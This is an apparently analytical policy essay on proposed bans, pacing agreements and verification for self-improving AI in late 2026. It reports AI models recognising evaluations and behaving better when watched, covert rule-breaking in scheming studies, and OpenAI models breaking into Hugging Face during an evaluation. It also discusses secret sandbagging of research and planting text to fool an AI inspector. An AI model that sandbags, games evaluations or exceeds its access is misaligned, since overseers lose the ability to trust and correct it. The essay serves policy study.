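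A challenger's best argument might be that California is regulating work in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The decision helps California because it rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply for changing how people do business elsewhere.

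But the pork law applied to sales inside California. SB 27 would limit experiments that a company might run in a Texas data centre, on models it might never sell. California could argue that the people directing those experiments work in San Francisco, and that the effects of a dangerous model would not be confined to Texas. That argument would be much weaker if the developer moved its researchers out of the state. Legislators could strengthen their position by making compliance a condition of selling frontier models in California, though this would put less pressure on a company that kept its best models in-house.

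## Bills to forbid self-improving AI until safeguards exist

SB 27 would let AI companies keep automating their research, but more slowly. Some lawmakers want instead to forbid the most dangerous work, either until a government has rules for it or permanently. Four such proposals appeared between September and December 2026: two from members of the US Congress, one in the British Parliament and one in California's legislature.

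### The four proposals

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, described his Human Control Over AI Act to CNBC in late September, before introducing it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would create a federal agency to license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

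Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development". A new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, its level of support was unclear because they had not released the text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They unveiled the legislation on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

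The sponsors argue partly that the companies have already promised to stop. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour those pledges. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some training in August.

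In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It may still take narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November.

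California's SB 11, from state senator Jerry McNerney, would pause the development of recursive self-improvement. It belongs to a package introduced on 7 December that would also set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another McNerney bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators, Focal News reports.

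The table uses the wording of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Britain. That draft may differ from the version Sobel introduced.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | When the ban would end | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls | When federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |
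| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The pause would end once the agency had rules and a review process, but the ban on superintelligence would not | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| ControlAI's draft | Developing superintelligence, or automating AI research with "material autonomy" | The clauses creating these offences have no end date and no exception for licensed work | Up to life in prison, and fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
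| SB 11 | Developing recursive self-improvement | The pause is temporary, but Focal News gives no end date | Focal News gives none |

Under the British bill, a firm with a turnover of £40 billion could be fined £4 billion, plus about £5.5 million for each day it continued the offence. If the firm were convicted, the court would also have to order the model's weights, the training data and every copy destroyed, except for anything the court needed as evidence.

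Khanna's penalties for disabling safeguards may be the easiest of these to enforce, because prosecutors can use access records to identify who switched off a monitor, but would need experts to establish that a model was improving itself. Congress would have to write this offence carefully, because companies sometimes switch safeguards off for legitimate tests, as OpenAI did in its hacking evaluations. An exception for tests that the agency has approved in advance and that run in a properly isolated environment would probably be enough.

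### Why passing a test may prove little

The usual alternative to a ban is to let a company build a system and then block its use if it fails safety tests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that this approach does not work for long-term planning agents. These are AI systems that choose actions according to how much reward they expect over a long period.

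People can withhold an agent's reward, so a capable enough agent has a reason to stop them from interfering. Until it can do that with little risk of failing, it also has a reason to behave well. If a regulator tests such an agent in a sealed environment and the agent recognises the test, it will pass whether or not it is safe. The regulator could instead give the agent a real opportunity to seize control, but then the test itself could cause a catastrophe. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Since nobody could safely measure that capability in a finished agent, they suggested that regulators estimate it from the resources used to build the agent.

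A safety test is much less useful if dangerous models can recognise it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to 8.5%, only slightly below the 10% chance before testing.

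This worry was mostly theoretical when the Science article appeared. A year later, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one real interaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

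There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3, but the models also wrote more often that someone might be testing them. When the researchers altered this awareness, models misbehaved less if they believed they were being tested than if they did not. Part of the drop was therefore probably due to the models recognising tests more often.

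Anthropic found a similar problem in its own models. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. In early 2026, Apollo reported that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

All this supports the premise, but not completely. Failing a test is still informative, and models fail many of them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though they had recognised that they were in an evaluation. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see what changes. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose moderately in some tests. The method is useful, although researchers can't be sure it removes the recognition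 entirely.

It is also unclear how closely today's models resemble the agents in the Science article. Most of a model's tasks last hours, and its training doesn't obviously lead it to plan a year ahead. But companies are training models on increasingly long tasks, and a system that runs a research programme for months would resemble those agents much more closely. The argument is therefore strongest against letting such a system build its successors unsupervised, and considerably weaker as a case for pausing all advanced AI development, as Sanders and Casar would.

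### Three cases under four bills

A ban also has to identify the work it forbids. Consider three things that might happen in a laboratory:

- A model rewrites the software that runs it so that it answers 10% faster, and tests confirm that the answers have not changed.
- Engineers skim some training code written by a model, accept it and start the training run.
- An agent designs a successor, writes the code and starts the training run without asking anyone.

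Most people would call only the last of these clearly dangerous, and companies already do the first two all the time. The bills would treat them as follows.

| Proposal | Faster code | AI-written training code that engineers accept | Successor trained without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Unclear | Unclear | Probably banned |
| Sanders and Casar | Depends on what counts as "advanced AI development" | Paused | Paused |
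| ControlAI's draft | Possibly banned | Depends on when people approve the design | Banned |
| SB 11, if it covers only successors designed "without human input" | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |

According to Stan's summary, Khanna's proposal bans models that "recursively self-improve". An improvement is recursive only if it helps to produce another one. A court could reasonably apply the phrase to a company whose engineers accept training code written by each new model, since every model then helps to build a better one. It could just as reasonably decide that the engineers are doing the improving. Even an agent that trains its successor might not break the law until the successor had trained a model of its own, so the ban might apply only after recursive self-improvement had begun.

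Sanders and Casar avoid this question by looking at what a system can do, however a company builds it. Their pause would therefore stop both training runs, whoever wrote the code. But their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of late 2026 arguably meet this description already. If a judge agreed, the permanent ban would cover products that people use every day, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Another part of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors seem to fear.

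ControlAI's draft is the most carefully worded. An AI system acts with "material autonomy" if it materially influences the goals, designs or methods of AI research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. If engineers approve a design and then ask a model to write the code, the model is probably not acting autonomously. If the model chooses the design and engineers first see it in the finished code, their approval comes too late for the design stage, though still before the training run. A prosecutor would have to argue about where one stage ends and the next begins. Writing faster code could also count as AI research, because the draft's list of research activities includes optimising an AI system's components. But the draft applies only if AI does the research "to a substantial extent", so it should not cover an isolated speed-up.

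The draft's clause on dangerous skills, such as hacking, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research has no such wording. An engineer who approved designs without reading them might therefore keep the whole laboratory within the law. Sobel could largely fix this by adding the phrase to the clause on automated research, though a court would still need evidence of how much attention the engineer had paid.

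Focal News gives no definition of recursive self-improvement for SB 11, so the table uses a phrase from the governor's office, "without human input". As with AB 1, a company could avoid falling under that definition by keeping one person in the process.

### How precise a red line should be

For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about recursive self-improvement. Twenty of them ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about which red lines should trigger government action. Part of the difficulty, according to Field, is that a more precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain and abstract risk less well.

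A precise legal threshold can stop AI research too early or too late. One milestone his interviewees suggested was top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since announced models that matched the best human contestants, and no runaway self-improvement followed. A law that stopped AI research at that point would have been clear but premature. A ban on training runs started without a human signature could take effect too late, because a company could automate everything except the signature and still comply.

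One response is to write a broad prohibition and let officials update the details. ControlAI's draft does this for the skills it considers dangerous. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, and explain to Parliament which threats each precaution addresses and why it would work. They would have to review that explanation at least every six months. Six months is quick for a government, though METR's measure of the tasks AI can handle could more than double in that time. Letting officials update the details also leaves companies unsure of what will be legal next year, which is harder to defend when some of the offences carry a maximum sentence of life in prison.

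Field's interviewees all shared a more modest goal, that the government should know more about what companies are doing and be better able to forecast and respond. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal proposal from Representative George Whitesides, is closer to this. According to his office, it would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including how much work AI completes without human review. The Act wouldn't stop anyone from building AI, but the amount of unreviewed work would be a better basis for a red line than performance in a maths competition. Congress could require companies to report that figure now, while it debates where to draw the line.

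### Who has to prove what

A licensing law like Khanna's requires a company to show that its work is safe before starting. Anthropic appears to prefer nearly the reverse. Its confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) adds that evaluators would need no licence and that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

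The burden of proof determines the outcome when nobody knows how large a risk is. Suppose experts put the chance that a training run will lead to catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, and can't narrow the range. An agency that required a company to prove the risk was below 1% would refuse permission, while a judge who saw the same evidence but required the government to prove that catastrophe was imminent would let the run continue.

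If Cohen and his co-authors are right that passing tests cannot establish a capable agent's safety, a strict licensing law would in practice ban such agents permanently. Khanna's ban ends when safeguards exist and the agency approves, but the agency would lack good evidence for approving. Under Anthropic's draft, the same lack of evidence would favour the company.

Anthropic's approach has the advantage that officials would have to justify a costly order to a judge. But "imminent" is a poor word for a hazard like a flaw in training code, which might pass through several generations of models before it did visible harm. A fairer compromise would make the burden depend on the activity. A company could release an ordinary update unless the government objected, but would need permission before it let agents train successors without human approval.

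ControlAI's draft relies on criminal law, so prosecutors would normally have to prove everything, but two presumptions would help them. If a company's work materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. If the company had also ignored the prescribed precautions, and this was materially connected with that risk, the court could treat it as reckless unless evidence suggested otherwise. Neither following a voluntary safety framework nor having good intentions, such as hoping to cure a disease, would be a defence to intentionally developing superintelligence.

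### What a ban could cost

A large part of the case against a ban is that it could delay cures for diseases. Some of Field's interviewees expected automated AI research to speed up science and improve medicine, and a delay would harm the people those advances could have helped. A narrow ban would limit this loss, since hospitals and scientists could keep using existing models and companies could keep improving them with people in charge. Sanders and Casar's pause would cause a much greater loss because it covers all advanced AI development.

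The harm from a pause also depends on how long it lasts. The bills would keep the pause in place until a new agency had staff, rules and a way of reviewing models. Governments are often slow to set these up, as the long delay to the US pathogen research policy showed. Congress could set a date for the pause to end unless it voted to extend it, but this would give companies a reason to obstruct the agency until then. Requiring a vote on whether to continue the pause, with no automatic end, might be better.

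A ban might also protect the companies that already lead. They could keep selling their best models while newcomers waited for permission to build competitors, and large firms could more easily afford licences, auditors and Khanna's compulsory insurance. NuScale's $500 million application suggests how expensive a strict licence can become. This objection is strong against a general pause but weaker against a ban on self-improvement alone, because that ban would mostly restrict the companies with models good enough to do the research. Self-improvement could also entrench a leader far more firmly than any licence. Six of Field's interviewees expected that the first company, government or AI to achieve it would pull permanently ahead.

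Work could also move abroad. A British ban would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could do the same research in California. SB 11 has a similar weakness within the United States. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, replies that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it everywhere. It argues that no government benefits if anyone anywhere builds a machine that nobody can control. This is true of such a machine, but governments might still want the advantages of getting close to building one. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek an international agreement. Without an agreement, a national ban would mostly set an example, except in the United States, where it would cover most of the leading companies.

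Neither proposed federal ban will advance before the new year. The next Congress begins on 3 January, Newsweek notes, and bills do not carry over between Congresses, so Khanna, Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs in the new one.

### Might AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has suggested that a ban may be less necessary than it seems. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he argued that an AI system that built a smarter successor would face the same danger people face when they build AI. The successor might have different goals and enough power to get rid of its creator. A system that cared about its own goals would therefore have good reason to wait until it knew how to make a successor share them.

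The argument is clever, and it exposes a weakness in the usual story, which often assumes that an AI system would regard a smarter version as itself. But it depends on which abilities develop first. Salib recognises that a system might learn to improve AI before it could understand the risk to itself. A system might also learn to give its successor the right goals, and then it would have no reason to wait. Neither case would reassure people much, since the goals would be the AI's.

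In most automated research today, the model doesn't decide whether to build a successor. Its developer tells it to make training faster or run an experiment, and it does. Companies select and train models to be good at this work, so they would probably retrain or replace one that openly refused. A model that refused secretly, by doing its research a little badly, would be harder to deal with. It would look less capable than it was, and a regulator using its test results to decide when a ban should apply would set the threshold in the wrong place.

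## An international agreement to pace AI research, and how it could be verified

A cap or ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to carry on, so companies and governments have a reason not to slow down alone. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier models asked for a way to slow down together. The United States and China have since begun to discuss the risks of AI, but if either country promised to limit automated research, inspectors could not yet check whether it was keeping that promise.

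### What Anthropic and the employees asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, so that safety research and institutions could keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the company as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic did not ask anyone to pause immediately, but it promised to research the systems that a credible pause would need, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

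That pledge depends on inspection systems that do not exist. Anthropic says well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which developer was ahead.

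The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Willison reports 1,324 signatories. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Like Anthropic, they wanted the means to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now.

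OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but not that most employees are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. Its mild wording probably helped attract signatures, but left open what "pacing" would involve.

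In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on and set up a pacing framework immediately. This would be quicker than waiting for a treaty. But competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, a problem that one of the OpenAI signatories raised in July. A deal among American companies also would not bind Chinese ones.

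### An if-then version of pacing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the employees' letter with a report meant to make "pacing" more specific. IFP found reasonable evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence on how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. For instance, benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

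IFP therefore proposes a conditional plan. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. IFP's examples of thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, and models improving faster than a set rate. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use them to serve customers, build new applications, make its models safer or help society withstand attacks.

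This plan is easier for sceptics to accept because AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Someone who doubts that self-improvement will take off can agree to a threshold they never expect anyone to reach. But IFP gives only example thresholds, and the guidelines it recommends would not commit anyone to act. An agreement with China would need numerical thresholds and an obligation to act on them.

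IFP's five criteria for what governments should do now are meant to keep the cost low if the danger turns out to be small. A measure should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if automated research proves harmless
- avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries
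- avoid creating a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse

The last criterion concerns misuse of the remedy itself. IFP's example is a regulator that concentrates power in a few companies, which could happen if only the largest could get permission to train frontier models. Officials could also misuse regulatory powers directly. The US government already has some blunt powers of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. IFP's proposed registry of AI chips would help verify a treaty, but a government could also use it to find and punish a company it disliked. This risk is a good reason to limit by law what officials may do with the information they collect.

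IFP makes 23 recommendations. The first group would give outsiders more information through voluntary disclosure by companies and laws on incident reports and whistleblowers. IFP also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it station staff inside frontier developers. CAISI would write the guidelines on thresholds. It and industry would jointly lead a consortium to build verification technology, with shared test hardware, prizes and eventually a data centre that outsiders could fully check.

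Other recommendations would tighten controls on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and models about eight months ahead, and that policy could at best extend that lead to more than two years. The lead may now be shorter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese open model only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

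IFP argues that a longer lead would give American companies time for safety work and give American diplomats leverage. That is plausible, but a longer lead may also make a deal harder. A country that is two years behind may suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind. Chinese officials would probably ask for access to chips in return for agreeing, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

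### When both sides would hold back

People often call the race to self-improvement a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tested this description with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally. If neither starts, both get 0.

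In one version the damage adds up, so each suffers 2r if both start. In the other, a second attempt adds no damage, as would happen if self-improvement either always destroys the internet or never does.

| Version | r | Both start | Only one starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up | 1/4 | 1/2 each | Starter 3/4, other −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| Damage adds up | 3/4 | −1/2 each | Starter 1/4, other −3/4 | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
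| Damage adds up | 3/2 | −2 each | Starter −1/2, other −3/2 | Neither starts |
| Damage does not add up | 3/2 | −1/2 each | Starter −1/2, other −3/2 | Each wants to do what the other does |

Only the second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who starts while the other holds back gets 1 − r instead of 0, so in both versions of the game, mutual restraint is stable without enforcement when r is greater than 1. When damage adds up and r is between 1/2 and 1, both players would gain from an agreement but each is tempted to break it.

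A small extension of Conitzer's game shows that imperfect inspections can remove that temptation. Suppose r is 3/4 and both sides have agreed to hold back. A side that cheats undetected gains 1/4, but if the other side finds out in time and starts as well, the cheat ends up with −1/2. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeds one in three. This threshold falls to one in nine if r is 0.9 and rises to two in three if r is 0.6, so countries that are more afraid of self-improvement can accept weaker inspections.

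The last row of the table is what game theorists call a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would like to light candles. If one tenant expects the other to light some, their own candles won't change whether the house burns down, so they might as well light a few too. Neither would light any if they trusted the other not to. With the numbers in the table, a player should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will start is below one in three. Inspections here serve to reassure each side that the other is holding back, since neither wants to be the only one to start.

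Many developers similarly argue that a rival will build self-improving AI anyway, so they may as well do it first. If they believe the danger is large and shared, they should be eager for inspections. A company that makes this argument but resists inspections probably either thinks the risk is lower than it says or expects to win something that the rival would otherwise take.

The model leaves out that second possibility, because in it a player loses nothing when the other gets the benefits. It also assumes that both sides face the same risk and know how large it is. Conitzer doubts that anyone does. At a workshop in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Their suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring that an AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed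 so widely because they were imagining completely different outcomes. Negotiators from two rival governments would have the same difficulty and less goodwill toward each other.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are easier to inspect than algorithms because they are physical, expensive and made by a few companies. IFP describes several methods of checking how a distrusted party uses its chips, but says none is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

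| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | Governments can make rough estimates now from sales records, satellite images and spying | Smuggled chips, undeclared domestic chips and chips rented abroad |
| Power meters | Whether a data centre is training a large model or running finished ones | Promising in early evidence, but only if nobody tries to fool the meter | Disguised training, and research done by finished models |
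| Records signed by the chip | Which code a chip ran | Current chips have a limited version | Work on unregistered chips, or on chips that someone has tampered with |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether a chip did what its owner declared | Not ready for use between hostile states | Work that the owner left out of the records |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the hardware and records match the declaration | Possible today, but intrusive | Sites that the inspectors do not know about |

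A power meter can detect the training of a large model because training makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces large, coordinated peaks in demand. Answering customers' questions uses less power and uses it more evenly. A cheat could disguise the pattern by adding dummy work, though this would use extra computing power. Detecting automated research is a more basic problem, because an AI agent that designs experiments is a finished model answering requests, and its power use may look much like that of a chatbot serving the public. Power meters would therefore help to verify a limit on large training runs, but would help little in determining whether people or AI were doing the research.

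Signed records could reveal more. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a short fingerprint of the code or model it is running. An inspector can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the declared one without seeing the model itself. This works only if nobody has extracted the key or altered the chip. Both countries would also have to trust the manufacturer, so China would need to accept signatures from Nvidia's chips and the United States those from Huawei's. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement in developing the technology might make other countries trust it less.

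Because a visiting inspector might also be a spy, IFP discusses a possible alternative in which a trusted AI system examines the confidential records, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The owner of the records could plant text in them that tricks the AI inspector, so IFP expects a constant contest between the two and recommends combining several verification methods. It also proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating without the others noticing. This would be a good use of money, because testing a method only on honest users shows very little about whether it can catch cheating.

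Until such methods work, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or on switching data centres off. Inspectors can easily tell that a data centre is drawing no power, but they would find it much harder to confirm that one serving millions of customers was doing no forbidden research. IFP therefore warns that, without better technology, "pacing" could in practice mean a pause.

### Small experiments and ideas

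None of these methods would reliably find a small secret laboratory. With cooling, 1,000 advanced chips might use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories use. If each chip did 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the laboratory would need nearly eight months to carry out 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a frontier model. But it could run 100 experiments of a thousandth that size in about three weeks. In a country with two million chips, a counting error of 0.05% could hide all of the laboratory's chips.

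Algorithmic ideas are even harder to detect. A better training method may fit on a page, and a researcher can remember it, take it to a new job or think of it during a pause. As with domestic limits, an agreement that covered only large training runs would let both sides save such ideas for later. The purpose of research is also hard to verify. IFP suggests that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only when it makes a model safer may be impossible to check even in principle.

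Developers still need many chips to turn a secret idea into a frontier model, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing that step. But this protection weakens over time. IFP says the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips when the agreement began, an equally dangerous one would need 10,000 a year later and 1,000 a year after that. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually inspectors would be looking for clusters as small as the secret laboratory's.

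### How often inspectors would have to come

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its traditional goals for how quickly to detect a diversion determine how often inspectors visit. The agency bases these goals roughly on how long a country would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb.

| Material | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | IAEA aims to detect diversion within |
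|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency can relax these goals for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

The closest AI equivalent to making a bomb part is probably building one new generation of model. If a generation takes four months, the table suggests inspections about every three months. If inspectors then need two weeks to analyse what they find and governments need two more to respond, a country that started cheating the day after a visit would face a response after about four months, just as it finished one generation. Inspecting 50 data centres on this schedule would take 200 visits a year, which is a lot of work but feasible.

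If a generation takes a week, the monthly inspections suggested in the first row would let a cheat complete four generations between visits. In the earlier example where R is 1.5, gains would grow more than fivefold in that month, whereas they would grow by just over a third between quarterly visits if generations took four months. Even weekly visits, 2,600 a year for the same 50 sites, would be too slow, because analysis and response alone would take four weeks. No schedule of visits would work, so the agreement would need instruments that report continuously, software that interprets their data within hours, and a response that both governments had settled in advance.

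A treaty could require a minimum wait between generations of AI systems, as SB 27 would in California. This would slow down everyone who obeyed it, but inspections have to be frequent enough to catch a country that doesn't. How frequent depends on how fast that country could develop each generation in secret with the chips it could hide. A strict count of chips might therefore do more than frequent visits, because a country with few hidden chips would probably need much longer for each generation.

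Countries have accepted permanent inspectors before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic cites as an example of successful verification, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. But that treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one would have proved cheating. AI inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on identical chips.

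Nuclear inspections have also failed in ways that would matter for AI. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in places that inspectors did not visit. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries knew what was happening but did not stop it. In Conitzer's game, detection deters cheating only if the other side can respond in time. A country that got several generations of AI ahead might be able to ignore the response.

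### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After the May 2026 summit between the United States and China, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

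US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

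BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it and that the US had tightened chip export limits just before they met. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The announced commitments do not limit the pace of research or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

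IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft common guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. Both steps are realistic because neither requires a promise to slow down. Companies from both countries set a small precedent when they signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

China's domestic rules would give it little to offer in a negotiation about automated research. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for some public services, mainly those that could influence public opinion. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company that used a model only to build the next one would therefore fall outside them. EU law has a similar gap, except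 that the Chinese exemption is explicit. A national technical committee's safety framework, revised in 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary guidance.

The incident channel could be useful sooner than a treaty, but the governments have not said publicly who will staff it or what will follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Its speed will also be limited by each country's own monitoring. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, Washington could not warn Beijing until the developer had noticed and reported it. When Hugging Face was broken into, it announced the incident four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.
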